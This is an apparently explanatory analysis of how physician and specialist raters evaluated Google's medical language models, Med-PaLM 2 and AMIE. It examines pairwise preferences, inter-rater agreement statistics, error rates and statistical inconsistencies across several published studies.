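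The number of paired ratings and two other details make it almost certain that only one physician rated each pair. First, Singhal and colleagues mention three or four raters per answer only for the single-answer format. Second, the margins of error are wide. The range for consensus is 70.2% to 75.5%, about what 1,058 separate ratings would give, and three ratings per pair would probably have narrowed it.

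The researchers state that they did not explicitly assess how much raters varied in their preferences, so there is no agreement figure for the study's headline result. The "very good" agreement reported in the same article applies to a different task. Several physicians did rank the same answers in the small bedside pilot, but those questions came from specialists rather than consumers.

In the preprint, Singhal and colleagues write that showing both answers together "intuitively reduces inter-rater variability", a remark that the journal version leaves out. The claim is partly plausible. A strict physician will probably be strict with both answers, so her strictness affects the comparison less than it would affect a single score. But physicians also differ in what they value. If one prefers a thorough answer and another a short one, they may choose differently even when they see both answers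 together.

The 72.9% for consensus could reflect very different levels of agreement among physicians. Every physician might have preferred the model's answer in the same 73% of pairs. At the other extreme, each physician might have had a 73% chance of preferring the model's answer in any pair, regardless of what the two answers said. Two physicians would then give the same verdict in only about 57% of pairs. The ratings would identify the questions on which the model did worse only in the first case.

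Even without repeated ratings, Google could publish each physician's results. If the 15 physicians divided the pairs evenly, each judged about 70. That is enough to show whether nearly all of them favoured the model or a few who strongly favoured it raised the average.

### Why the two formats gave different results

The larger sample made the pairwise results more precise, but it can't explain most of the contrast with the single-answer results. When answers were rated singly, the model scored 91.7% on consensus and the physicians scored 92.1%. More questions would have narrowed the margins of error but probably wouldn't have given the model a large lead.

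The bigger reason is that most answers were already in the best category. If two answers agree with consensus, they get the same single-answer rating even if one is clearer or more complete. Singhal and colleagues also used the single-answer format to compare Med-PaLM 2 with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found comparable ratings on most measures. In pairwise ranking, physicians could prefer one answer over another for small differences, and on recall of knowledge they called a tie in only 11% of pairs.

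The wording of the recall question also changed. In the single-answer format, physicians judged whether an answer contained "any evidence of correct recall of knowledge", as Singhal and colleagues put it in the first preprint. One relevant fact is enough for a yes, and the model's and the physicians' answers both scored 97.1%. In the pairwise format, physicians had to say which answer showed better recall, and they chose the model's in 80.1% of pairs and the physician's in 8.8%. An answer with six correct facts can easily beat one with two, so the model's lead partly reflects its longer answers.

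For the same reason, the 72.9% for consensus doesn't mean that the physicians' answers usually departed from it. If the 140 questions are typical of the larger set, only about 8% of the physicians' answers failed to agree with consensus, so in most of the pairs that the model won, the physician's answer would probably have passed on its own.

The results for harm are harder to reconcile. When physicians rated answers one at a time, they found no possible harm in 92.9% of those written by physicians. By that standard, the physician's answer could be more harmful than the model's in at most about 7% of pairs, but when raters compared the two directly, they judged it more harmful in 41.8%. Seeing a fuller answer may have alerted them to a real danger, such as a missing warning to seek urgent care. Alternatively, raters who already preferred the model's answer may have marked it as safer without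 any particular harm in mind. Agreement between raters wouldn't show which explanation is right, because several physicians could share the same general preference. Researchers would also need to ask them what harm they expected, and to whom.

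## Do specialists and generalists prefer the same answers?

Consumer questions, such as how long a sprained ankle takes to heal, are a poor test of whether a rater's training matters, because answering them doesn't usually require a specialist. The bedside pilot by Singhal and colleagues used harder questions. For each question, generalists and specialists ranked three answers, one each from Med-PaLM 2, a generalist and a specialist.

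### Twenty questions from hospital specialists

The questions came from a consultation service that Stanford Medicine offered in 2017 and 2018. Specialists sent in questions that arose while they treated patients, and a team analysed de-identified patient records and wrote a report in reply. For example, a cardiologist might have asked which of two blood thinners causes more bleeding in patients with failing kidneys.

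The service had received 100 questions. The researchers removed those that needed information an outside physician wouldn't have, such as how often Stanford ordered a particular test, and 66 remained. Three clinicians each picked a third of these, covering several specialties, then resolved their disagreements and kept 20. None of them had access to Med-PaLM 2, so they couldn't have favoured questions it answered well.

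For each question, a specialist in the same field as the original questioner wrote one answer and a generalist wrote another. Both could use any references and had no time limit. Med-PaLM 2 drafted an answer, split the draft into claims, searched Google for evidence on them, summarized the pages it found and wrote a new answer from the summaries. The researchers left the draft out of this last step because the model would otherwise have tended to stick to it.

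Eleven generalists and one specialist then ranked the three answers from most to least useful, without knowing who had written them. One figure caption could be read to mean that each group gave eleven ratings, but according to the methods section there were twelve raters, only one of them a specialist. The specialist rater also came from the field of the question, and none of the raters had written answers.

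The specialists preferred the model's answer to the generalist's 65% of the time, while the generalists rated the two about equally. Both groups preferred the specialist's answer to the model's about 60% of the time.

### Plurality and averaged rankings

Singhal and colleagues summarized the rankings in two ways. In the plurality results, the answer that the most raters ranked first wins the question, however narrow its lead. For the averaged results, the researchers split each ranking into pairs and pooled the pairs from all raters. For example, if a rater puts the model first, the specialist second and the generalist third, that counts as a win for the model over each of the others and a win for the specialist over the generalist.

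Plurality and averaging can give different results. Suppose five generalist raters rank the model's answer first, four rank the generalist's first, and two rank the specialist's first and the model's last. The model's answer wins by plurality, but six of the eleven raters prefer the generalist's answer to it. Similarly, in the pilot, by plurality the generalist raters favoured the model's answers more often than answers written by generalists, but the two were about equal in the averaged results.

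With only one specialist per question, the specialists' 65% presumably means 13 questions out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 85%. If the specialists had chosen at random, the model would have won at least 13 questions about 13% of the time. They preferred specialist answers to the model's about 60% of the time, which would be 12 questions out of 20, with an interval from 36% to 81%.

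The generalists supplied 220 rankings, but these covered only 20 questions. Each question had only one generalist answer, so a few weak answers could have changed the result. Specialists preferred the model 65% of the time and generalists about 50%, a difference of three questions. Distinguishing a true 65% preference among specialists from an even split would take roughly 85 questions, each rated by one specialist.

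### Were the answers equally safe?

All twelve raters also judged whether anything in an answer was so incorrect that it could harm a patient. The table shows how many of the 20 answers from each source were rated harmless.

| Who judged the answers harmless | Med-PaLM 2 | Generalists' answers | Specialists' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one specialist rater | 17 | 19 | 18 |
| More than 80% of the eleven generalists | 16 | 17 | 15 |

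To pass, an answer had to be judged safe by more than 80% of the eleven generalists, which means at least nine, so it failed if three thought it could cause harm. Under a simple majority, all the answers seem to have passed. The specialists' own answers failed most often with the generalists, who may have noticed real mistakes or distrusted treatments they didn't know.

Singhal and colleagues conclude that the results don't suggest a substantial difference in harm, but with only 20 questions, they could have missed one. If specialists flag three answers in 20, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 38%. For one in 20, it could be from almost zero to 25%.

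### Why the two groups may have differed

Singhal and colleagues suggest that specialists may be better at telling the model's answers apart from a physician's. For example, a cardiologist might notice that a generalist's answer relies on an outdated guideline, while another generalist would accept it. If so, specialists should also have seen more clearly where the model fell short of a specialist, but both groups preferred the specialists' answers to the model's by about the same margin. The specialist raters also considered only one of the generalists' answers harmful, compared with three of the model's, so their objection to the generalists' answers was probably not about safety.

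Generalists may also favour answers like their own. They might want a short recommendation, while a specialist wants the trial results behind it. This is probably not the main reason, though, because the generalist raters put the specialists' answers first most often, rather than the generalists'.

The wording of the task may also have mattered. On the form, raters chose the response that was most useful "as an answer to your original question", so they had to imagine being the specialist who had asked it. A colleague in the same field can do this more easily than a generalist, who might, for instance, value an explanation of basic terms that the specialist doesn't need.

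Chance is the simplest explanation for a difference of three questions, and nothing in the published results rules it out. A larger study could separate the explanations in several ways:

- Several specialists could rank the answers to each question. If they detect real faults, they should agree with each other about which answers are worse.
- An editor could rewrite all three answers in the same style and at the same length. If the generalists then changed their rankings and the specialists didn't, style was probably part of the reason.
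- Raters could give a reason for each ranking, and another physician could check whether the faults they mention are real.

### Heart disease: more preferred, but more errors

In late 2024, two preprints tested AMIE in narrower fields. The motive was a worldwide shortage of specialists, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards specialist care and real-world validation*. The raters were subspecialists, physicians trained in one part of a specialty.

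In *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (2024), O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues used test results from 204 consecutive patients at a Stanford centre for inherited heart disease. AMIE and three general cardiologists from outside Stanford each wrote assessments based on text reports of scans, heart tracings and other tests. The general cardiologists, though specialists, had the role that generalists had in the bedside pilot. Four subspecialists from the Stanford centre compared the assessments without knowing who had written them.

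Judging each assessment as a whole, the subspecialists preferred AMIE's in 45.1% of cases and the cardiologists' in 39.7%, which was not a significant difference, and called the rest ties. AMIE led significantly, by 9 to 20 percentage points, in five of the ten domains, including management and which further tests to order. The researchers call the other five equivalent, but the confidence intervals are wide. The 90% interval for the overall preference runs from a 5-point lead for the cardiologists to a 16-point lead for AMIE.

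The subspecialists also judged each assessment separately, and found clinically significant errors in 20.6% of AMIE's assessments, almost twice the 10.8% they found in the cardiologists'. They still preferred AMIE's management plans more often, so their preferences alone don't show this difference in error rates. About 65% of AMIE's errors involved unnecessary care, mostly extra or repeat tests, while 92% of the cardiologists' errors were omissions. A subspecialist might reasonably prefer a plan with one unnecessary scan to one that omits screening the patient's family.

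Only one subspecialist probably judged each case, because the published percentages match whole numbers out of 204. For the assessment as a whole, the percentages correspond to 92 wins for AMIE, 81 for the cardiologists and 31 ties. If each case had only one judge, agreement between subspecialists can't be measured.

The preprint also tested AMIE as an assistant. After two months, the general cardiologists saw AMIE's assessments and could revise their own. The subspecialists preferred the revised version in 63.7% of cases and the original in 3.4%. The study had no group that reassessed the cases without AMIE, so some of this improvement could have come from looking at the case a second time.

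The journal version, published in February 2026, addressed this problem with a randomized trial. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) had two general cardiologists assess each of 107 patients, one with AMIE's help and one without. This version of AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the cardiologists could also chat with it and look at the original scans. Each pair of assessments was judged by only one of three subspecialists, so the trial can't provide an agreement score either.

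The subspecialists preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7% (reported p = 0.02). The researchers' test treats the two percentages as independent, but a win for one assessment is always a loss for the other. A sign test, which compares wins with losses and ignores ties, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.13 for the assisted assessment's 50 wins and 35 losses. The evidence on errors is stronger because the researchers used a test suited to paired cases. The subspecialists found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assisted assessments and 24.3% of unassisted ones (p = 0.033).

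The trial didn't compare AMIE on its own against the cardiologists, so it doesn't show whether the newer model still makes more errors than they do. The cardiologists who used it reported a likely clinically significant hallucination, meaning invented information, in 6.5% of cases.

### Breast cancer: full marks for senior oncologists

AMIE did less well against senior physicians in the other 2024 preprint. Palepu, Dhillon and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Specialist-level Oncology Care*, tested it on 50 invented breast cancer cases written by three breast oncologists. Thirty described patients who had not yet been treated, and 20 described patients whose cancer had progressed despite treatment. AMIE again ran on PaLM 2, with web search and a step for criticizing and revising its own draft.

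Two internal medicine trainees, two first-year oncology fellows (physicians starting specialist training) and two attendings (experienced general oncologists) answered the same treatment questions. Five breast cancer specialists then rated the plans. The table shows the share of favourable ratings on six of the axes.

| Axis | AMIE | Internal medicine trainees | Oncology fellows | Attendings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
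| Standard of care | 75% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Surgical plan | 91% | 70% | 74% | 100% |
| Hormonal therapy after surgery | 87% | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| Genetic testing | 87% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Not harmful | 76% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| No hallucinations | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The specialists' ratings differed far more between groups than those of the physicians who rated Med-PaLM 2's answers to consumer questions. But some of the specialists' scores are suspiciously uniform. They rated the attendings favourably in every case on all the axes reported, whereas in the Med-PaLM 2 study, physicians answering consumer questions didn't receive 100% favourable ratings on any axis.

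Trainees and fellows may have scored zero because they made the same omission every time, such as leaving out hormonal therapy. The attendings' perfect scores could mean that their plans were sound, or that the raters readily approved plans that resembled their own practice. Palepu and colleagues collected three ratings of each AMIE plan to assess agreement between raters, but only one rating of each clinician's plan. Any agreement would therefore apply only to the model's responses, as with Med-PaLM 2.

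### Rare diagnoses with a known answer

A list of possible diagnoses can be checked against the correct one, whereas several different treatment plans may be reasonable. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025; preprint 2023) used this in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, which drew on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal publishes the final diagnosis with each case. Two of 20 generalist clinicians read each case, and each wrote a differential diagnosis, first unaided and then with help. One could use search engines and standard medical references, and the other could also use AMIE.

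AMIE's own list contained the correct diagnosis in 59.1% of cases, compared with 33.6% for the unaided clinicians. The clinicians reached 44.4% using search and 51.7% using AMIE. They had images and tables that AMIE lacked, but they were generalists working on cases from many fields. In the 33 paediatric cases, AMIE's list contained the diagnosis 45.5% of the time and the unaided clinicians' lists 22.7%, though a paediatrician might well have done better than these generalists.

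Raters still have to decide whether "inflammation of the heart muscle" matches a more specific final diagnosis, but they have much less room for personal preference. The study's other two axes, comprehensiveness and appropriateness, left more room for it. Raters were instructed to judge both by comparing each list with the one they had just written themselves. A rater who had missed a plausible disease might see no reason to credit a list that included it. Having several raters judge each case could reveal this problem, and McDuff and colleagues recommend analyzing agreement between raters when directly comparing systems.

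### Do models near human level need more specialized raters?

Singhal and colleagues state their conclusion from the bedside pilot more strongly in the introduction than in the results. In the introduction, they write that evaluation by highly specialized experts "becomes crucial" as models approach human level. In the results, they say only that it may be important, which fits the evidence better.

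In the pilot, specialists rated the model more favorably than generalists did, at least when comparing its answers with a generalist's. Specialist raters alone would have put Med-PaLM 2 ahead, while generalist raters alone would have produced a tie. If the difference is real, the choice of raters can change a study's main result. The pilot had no independent measure of which answers were better, so the difference doesn't show that the specialists were right.

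The heart disease and breast cancer studies show that subspecialists can find faults in a model that performs well. Neither study had generalist raters, so they don't show whether generalists would have missed those faults. A general cardiologist, for example, might also have noticed that AMIE recommended a scan the patient had already had. The cases were also much harder than consumer questions, so the answers could differ more in quality, whoever rated them.

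Narrow fields have few specialists who can act as raters, and all the specialist raters in both heart disease studies came from the same Stanford centre. While preparing AMIE for the 2024 study, the researchers had a specialist cardiologist choose between versions of its answers for five patients, and gave it four more cases with sample answers written by a specialist. This could have made AMIE's answers more like what physicians at the centre prefer to read. In the 2026 article, O'Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge a possible institutional bias, which they tried to limit by using different specialists for development and evaluation.

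Researchers could test the claim directly by asking several general cardiologists and several subspecialists from different hospitals to judge the same pairs of assessments. Some pairs should contain errors that an independent panel has already confirmed. Subspecialists would be worth the extra cost if they found more of those errors and agreed with each other on the cases where they disagreed with the general cardiologists.

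## How firmly did specialists agree that AMIE matched primary care physicians?

In both of Google's main AMIE studies, three specialists rated every case, and the researchers published an agreement score for each axis. Most scores are above 0.8, which the researchers call "almost perfect". But the scores measure agreement on whether AMIE did at least as well as the primary care physician, which is a lenient test. On most axes specialists rarely said AMIE did worse, and that alone can push the score close to 1.

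### AMIE's lead in the first study

Tu and colleagues recruited 33 specialists, 18 in India, 12 in North America and three in the UK. The specialists had a median of five years' post-training experience. Each rated both AMIE's and the primary care physician's consultations for scenarios from their own field and region, so Canadian lung specialists rated the Canadian respiratory cases.

By the median of the three scores, AMIE did significantly better than the PCPs on 30 of the 32 axes. The two exceptions were escalation (whether the patient was correctly told to have an in-person or video appointment) and the absence of confabulation (invented information).

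In the 2024 preprint, 23 specialists rated the consultations and AMIE did significantly better on 28 of 32 axes, according to *Human-Computer Interaction*, a review of research on AI and communication in healthcare. The journal version had ten more scenarios and ten more specialists. Either addition could have made AMIE's lead significant on two more axes, so the increase from 28 to 30 means little.

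Tu and colleagues describe AMIE as "non-inferior" on the other two axes. In a clinical trial, this usually means that the researchers chose a margin in advance, such as five percentage points, and showed that the new treatment was not worse by more than that. The article describes no such margin, only tests for a difference. The specialists' scores on these two axes therefore didn't show that either AMIE or the physicians were better, which is weaker evidence than showing that the two were equally good.

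### A tie counts as agreement

To calculate κ, Tu and colleagues turned each specialist's two scores into a yes-or-no verdict on whether AMIE did at least as well as the PCP. Suppose three cardiologists rate a pair of consultations for empathy. The first gives AMIE 5 and the PCP 2, the second gives both 4, and the third gives both 2. All three verdicts are "yes", so the case counts as full agreement, even though the first cardiologist thinks AMIE was far better and the other two disagree about whether both were good or poor.

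Comparing two scores from the same specialist does largely cancel out her strictness, because a strict specialist is probably strict with both AMIE and the PCP. A referee for the second AMIE study complained that it was hard to tell "slightly" from "somewhat" on the rating form. Liévin and colleagues, who ran that study, replied that raters do draw these lines in different places, which is why every specialist rated both AMIE and the PCP.

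The researchers could have kept this advantage while separating wins, ties and losses. Suppose specialists say that AMIE was better in 48% of cases, equal in 48% and worse in 4%, and that their verdicts are statistically independent. Two specialists would agree 46% of the time, and Randolph's κ would be 0.19. Merging wins and ties into "at least as good" raises κ to 0.85 for the same verdicts, which changes the label from "slight" to "almost perfect".

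The published κ values therefore measure only how far specialists agreed that AMIE wasn't worse, not how far they agreed with the study's main claim that it was better.

### From 0.51 for medication history to 0.91 for thorough explanations

Tu and colleagues report "substantial" or "almost perfect" agreement on 31 of the 32 axes. The exception was eliciting the patient's medication history, where agreement was "moderate" (κ = 0.51).

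With three raters and a yes-or-no verdict, each case is either unanimous or split two to one. This makes it possible to convert Randolph's κ into the share of cases that were split:

share of split cases = 0.75 × (1 − κ)

A κ of 0.51 means the specialists split on about 37% of cases, or roughly 58 of the 159. A κ of 0.89, the score for showing empathy, means they split on about 8%, or 13 cases. The table gives the share of split cases for seven axes. Its last two columns are explained below.

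| Axis | Randolph's κ | Cases with a split verdict | Base rate at which independent raters would get this κ | Highest possible base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting medication history | 0.51 | 37% | 85.7% | 87.8% |
| Escalation recommendation | 0.64 | 27% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Eliciting past medical history | 0.66 | 26% | 90.6% | 91.5% |
| Management plan | 0.69 | 23% | 91.5% | 92.3% |
| No confabulation | 0.83 | 13% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
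| Showing empathy | 0.89 | 8% | 97.2% | 97.3% |
| Explaining information comprehensively | 0.91 | 7% | 97.7% | 97.8% |

The supplement gives no margins of error. By a rough calculation, they are about ±0.10 for medication history and ±0.06 for empathy, so the difference between those two is real, but the difference between escalation and the management plan could easily be due to chance. These margins don't account for the choice of specialists, only for the choice of cases.

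The specialists agreed more on communication than on clinical judgement. The average κ is 0.88 for the five axes on how well the doctor explained things and 0.76 for the ten on diagnosis and management. This is surprising, because the specialists had the correct diagnosis and notes on the ideal plan, which should have helped them agree on the clinical axes. The most likely reason is that they rated AMIE worse than the PCP less often on communication, which left less room for disagreement.

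On confabulation, for example, AMIE had no significant lead, yet the specialists' agreement was "almost perfect" (κ = 0.83). If specialists found no invented information in most consultations, whether by AMIE or the physicians, most of their verdicts would have been ties, which count towards agreement.

### Averaging over specialties and countries

Different specialists rated different scenarios, so Tu and colleagues calculated κ separately for each combination of location and specialty, then averaged the results. Most of these groups had about 15 scenarios, and each seems to have had about three specialists, since 12 North American specialists covered four main specialties and three UK specialists covered one. With 15 scenarios, one split verdict lowers κ by 0.09.

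The supplement doesn't list each group's κ, so the average doesn't show whether one group disagreed much more than the rest. For example, the management plan's average of 0.69 could come from nine groups with a κ of 0.75 and one with 0.15.

Averaging can also make agreement on individual cases look better than it is. Suppose AMIE was never worse in half of the groups, and in the other half each specialist independently said "at least as good" 72% of the time. The overall base rate is then 86%. The formula for independent raters gives a κ of 0.52 at that rate, but the average over the groups is 0.60. The extra 0.08 comes from differences between specialties, not from specialists agreeing about particular patients. AMIE's performance did vary by specialty, at least for diagnosis. Tu and colleagues found that it matched or surpassed the PCPs in every specialty except obstetrics, gynaecology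 and urology, and that its lead was largest in respiratory and internal medicine.

However, the average draws on about ten separate panels, so a single group of like-minded specialists couldn't have produced the high scores on nearly every axis.

### Did the specialists agree on individual cases?

Tu and colleagues chose Randolph's κ because, on several axes, specialists rarely rated AMIE worse than the PCP. But when such ratings are rare, even independent raters get a high κ. Their expected κ is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the base rate of "at least as good" verdicts. The fourth column of the table gives the *p* that would produce each κ. Independent raters would reach the 0.51 for medication history if about 86% of their verdicts were "at least as good", and the 0.89 for empathy if about 97% were.

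The last column is an upper limit. Every split case includes at least one "worse" verdict, so if 37% of cases were split, at least 12% of all verdicts were "worse". The two columns are close together, so the specialists can't have agreed much less than chance would predict. The further the real base rate was below the figure in the fourth column, the more the specialists agreed on which consultations AMIE handled worse.

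The article doesn't give the base rates. Its chart of specialist ratings uses median scores, but the base rates have to be calculated from each specialist's own comparison of the two consultations. For example, if half of AMIE's median scores and a quarter of the PCPs' were "very favourable", that wouldn't show how often a specialist rated AMIE lower than the PCP on the same case.

The missing figure makes a large difference. The next table shows Fleiss' κ, which corrects for the base rate, under several assumptions.

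| Axis | Assumed base rate | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting medication history (Randolph's κ 0.51) | 85% | 0.04 |
| | 80% | 0.23 |
| | 75% | 0.35 |
| Showing empathy (Randolph's κ 0.89) | 97% | 0.05 |
| | 95% | 0.42 |
| | 90% | 0.69 |

For empathy, a base rate of 97% would mean that the specialists hardly agreed on which consultations were worse, while a base rate of 90% would mean that they largely agreed. Both rates are plausible for a system that the specialists clearly preferred on average, so the first study doesn't show whether they agreed on individual cases.

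The low score for medication history is also ambiguous. Specialists may have different ideas of what a good medication history includes. For example, one might insist on questions about herbal remedies, while another is satisfied with a list of prescriptions. Or AMIE may have done worse than the PCP more often on this axis, and the specialists agreed about as well as they did on the others.

### One measure that separated wins from ties

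Tu and colleagues did use a three-way measure once, when checking whether a language model could stand in for the specialists. It covered four axes that patient actors had also rated, including maintaining the patient's welfare. For each of the 159 pairs of consultations, the researchers took the median of the three specialists' scores for AMIE and the median for the PCP, and noted whether AMIE's was higher, equal or lower. They then calculated how often an individual specialist's scores put the two consultations in the same order as the medians, which they call rank-order agreement.

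This is a stricter test than the yes-or-no verdict, because a specialist who calls a tie no longer counts as agreeing with one who thinks AMIE won. But each specialist's scores help set the median, so each specialist is compared partly with their own scores.

The earlier example of independent specialists, with 48% wins, 48% ties and 4% losses, shows how much this matters. If we simplify the arithmetic by using the median of the three verdicts rather than of the scores, a specialist would match the panel's median 72% of the time, although any two specialists would match each other only 46% of the time. A fourth specialist with the same rates of wins, ties and losses, whose verdict didn't count towards the median, would match it 48% of the time. Comparing each specialist with the other two would remove the problem.

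The researchers charted the results but didn't give the values in the text. They concluded that the automatic grader was about as accurate as the specialists at predicting the median ranking. The grader's own rankings didn't count toward the median, so if anything the comparison was biased against it.

AMIE itself was the grader. The researchers first gave it several consultations with human ratings and asked it to explain each rating. They then used five of these examples, one for each point on the scale, to show it how to rate a new consultation. This worked better than giving it the examples without explanations, or giving it only the rating scale.

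AMIE was therefore scoring its own consultations against those of physicians. If its scores simply favored its own style, it would still have agreed with the specialists whenever they also preferred AMIE. The researchers compared AMIE's accuracy with random guessing, including guessing each result in proportion to how often it occurred. A grader that always gives the most common answer would be a tougher comparison. If AMIE's median was higher in 60% of pairs, a grader that always picked AMIE would be right 60% of the time.

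### The second study went from one rater to three

In the version of the disease management study first submitted to *Nature*, only one specialist rated each case. A referee asked whether there was any information on agreement or whether "only a single rater" had been used. Liévin and colleagues replied that they had since collected three ratings for every case. The revised article reports the medians of those ratings, along with agreement scores.

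Adding raters didn't overturn the main findings. Another referee's summary of the first submission describes AMIE's plans as non-inferior to the PCPs' and better aligned with guidelines, as the published article does. The peer review file also includes one result from the first submission: specialists found the follow-up recommendations appropriate in 100% of AMIE's cases and 98% of the PCPs'. The closest published figures, for the second visit, are 100% and 97%.

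Taking a median tends to widen the gap between two groups, so some of AMIE's published lead may come from using medians instead of single ratings. A full comparison of the two would show how much.

### Three specialists for ten scenarios

Liévin and colleagues divided the 100 scenarios equally among five specialties and two locations, making ten groups of ten. They recruited 30 specialists, a different three for each group.

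The ten scenarios in each group covered only five conditions. Liévin and colleagues wrote two scenarios for each condition and made one harder, for instance by having the patient give inconsistent information or adding a second disease. In the Indian lung group, the conditions were chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, tuberculosis, pulmonary fibrosis, sleep apnoea and acute bronchitis. The tuberculosis ratings therefore come from three lung specialists in India, who judged two invented patients.

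The specialists also differed widely in experience. Those in India had a median of five years after training, and those in North America had 12. The three Indian specialists in the obstetrics, gynaecology and urology group had one, three and three years, while the North American cardiologists had three, 14 and 26.

Some of the specialists apparently rated cases outside their own field. The raters for the neurological and musculoskeletal scenarios are all listed as neurologists, but the scenarios included rheumatoid arthritis and osteoarthritis of the knee, which neurologists don't usually treat. The group for obstetrics, gynaecology and urology rated cases of both perimenopause and an enlarged prostate. A urologist may know no more about perimenopause than the PCP whose plan he is rating.

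No scenario had raters from both India and North America, so the study can't show whether specialists in the two places would agree about the same plan. A lung specialist in India, who may see tuberculosis every week, might expect different tests than a colleague in Toronto would.

Before the study, the specialists practised on 20 other scenarios to get used to the form and its instructions. During the study, Liévin and colleagues showed them all three visits of a scenario at once so that they could judge with full information, but had them rate each visit separately. A poor impression of the first visit could therefore affect the scores for the other two, so the 300 visits are not independent tests.

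### Almost no split verdicts

The agreement scores in the second study are even higher than in the first. They range from 0.67 to 1.00 and are above 0.8 on 41 of the 46 axes. The researchers calculated them the same way, counting ties in AMIE's favour.

Liévin and colleagues don't explain how they combined the three visits, but they seem to have used one verdict per specialist for each scenario. With 100 scenarios in equal groups, each split verdict would then lower the average κ by 0.0133, so κ could only be 1.00, 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93 and so on, with gaps at values such as 0.98 and 0.94. Of the 46 published scores, 45 fit this pattern. If each visit had counted separately, roughly a quarter of the scores would probably have fallen in the gaps. If there was one verdict per scenario, the number of split scenarios can be calculated from κ.

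The table shows this number next to the share of AMIE's and the PCPs' plans that received a favourable majority or median rating at each visit.

| Axis | Visit 1, AMIE and PCPs | Visit 2, AMIE and PCPs | Visit 3, AMIE and PCPs | Randolph's κ | Split scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall | 95%, 72% | 96%, 80% | 98%, 81% | 0.92 | 6 |
| Appropriate treatments recommended | 87%, 66% | 90%, 62% | 94%, 71% | 0.99 | 1 |
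| Treatments precise enough | 96%, 62% | 95%, 65% | 95%, 67% | 0.99 | 1 |
| Investigations precise enough | 98%, 87% | 99%, 82% | 98%, 82% | 1.00 | 0 |

AMIE's clearest advantage was the precision of its treatment plans. Liévin and colleagues explain that it named the drug, dose, duration and route, where an earlier version might only have advised the patient's doctor to "prescribe an antibiotic". Specialists can check fairly easily whether a plan states a dose, so they are likely to agree on this axis.

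A κ of 1.00 means less when AMIE almost always passes. On a yes-or-no axis, a specialist can rate AMIE worse only by failing it and passing the PCP. If AMIE passes every time, nobody can rate it worse, and κ is 1.00 even if the specialists disagree about every one of the PCPs' plans. This is close to what happened with follow-up recommendations, where AMIE scored 100% at the second visit.

It can't fully explain the score for appropriate treatments. Most of the specialists found AMIE's treatments inappropriate in 13 scenarios at the first visit, ten at the second and six at the third. They could have disagreed about whether AMIE did worse than the PCP in any of these, but they split on only one scenario. Across all ten yes-or-no axes, the specialists split on about 11 in 1,000 sets of three verdicts. In the first study, κ on the yes-or-no axes was between 0.64 and 0.85, which implies splits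 in 11% to 27% of cases.

There are at least two possible explanations. The specialists may really have agreed on almost every case, perhaps because AMIE failed mainly on scenarios where the PCP also failed. That would be the strongest evidence in either study that specialists see the same faults. Or the researchers may have merged the three visits before comparing the specialists, for example by taking each specialist's most common rating. If AMIE failed at one visit and passed at the other two, merging would hide the failure and any disagreement about it. The second explanation fits the apparent use of one verdict per scenario, but the published description isn't detailed enough to confirm it.

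### Where agreement was lowest

The lowest κ in the second study was 0.67, which implies split verdicts in 25 of the 100 scenarios. It was for an axis called "guideline entailment overall", which appears to correspond to whether AMIE and the PCPs chose guidelines that applied to the patient. AMIE and the PCPs scored almost the same on that question, at 91% and 87% for the first visit, 92% and 94% for the second, and 91% and 92% for the third.

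None of these differences was significant, although AMIE selected guidelines better than the PCPs at the first visit, according to the article's discussion. When two sides are this close, specialists more often have reason to say "worse", and κ falls even if they rate as carefully as before.

Agreement rose from 0.51 in the first study to 0.85 in the second on medication history, from 0.64 to 0.96 on escalation, and from 0.69 to 0.92 on the management plan. A newer version of AMIE that did worse than the PCP less often would have raised all three scores, even without clearer instructions or better raters. The scenarios and the PCPs also differed between the two studies.

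### Evidence on individual cases in the second study

The second article comes closer than the first to giving a base rate. For ten axes of management reasoning, such as adjusting a plan when symptoms change, Liévin and colleagues report how often AMIE or the PCP had the higher median score. PCPs scored higher in a median of 7% of comparisons. If 93% of individual verdicts were that AMIE was "at least as good", raters whose verdicts were unrelated would get a κ of 0.74. The published κ values for these axes are higher, between 0.84 and 0.93, which suggests that the specialists agreed to some extent on which cases AMIE handled worse.

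However, the 7% pools specialists and patient actors, who may have favoured the PCPs at different rates. If PCPs won only 2% of the specialists' comparisons, independent raters would get a κ of 0.92, leaving little sign that the specialists agreed on individual cases. Separate figures for the specialists' verdicts would settle this.

How firmly the specialists agreed on the overall management plan depends on a few scenarios. They split on six of the 100. Suppose one specialist said AMIE was worse in each of those six and the other two disagreed. Fleiss' κ is then −0.02 if there were no scenarios where all three said AMIE was worse, 0.31 if there was one, and 0.58 if there were three. The published score, Randolph's κ, is 0.92 in every case, so it doesn't show whether all three specialists ever judged AMIE worse in the same scenario.

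### Two p-values that don't fit

Two of the significance results in the second study don't match the percentages next to them. One is for follow-up recommendations at the second visit, where the article gives 100% for AMIE and 97% for the PCPs, with a p-value below 0.001. The researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only the scenarios where one side passed and the other failed. There can be only three of these here, which gives a p-value of 0.25 in the exact version of the test and about 0.08 in the approximate one.

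A referee had already questioned the same p-value when the percentages were 100% and 98%. Liévin and colleagues told the referees they had corrected one inconsistency in their statistics, but this result is still inconsistent.

The other case is whether treatments at the first visit followed the guidelines. AMIE scored 91% and the PCPs 87%, with a p-value of 0.014. A difference of four scenarios in 100 can't give a p-value below about 0.046 with this test, and correcting for multiple comparisons can only raise it. One of the percentages may be a misprint. Neither problem affects the largest differences, such as 95% and 72% for the overall plan, which are too big to be due to chance.

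### Specialists' ratings for two of the scenarios

The referees pressed the team to release more of its data, and one asked for both the scenarios and the specialists' gradings. The team has since published the scenario details and AMIE's output for all 120 scenarios, including the 20 used for practice. According to Liévin and colleagues, the detailed view with the specialists' gradings covers two sample scenarios.

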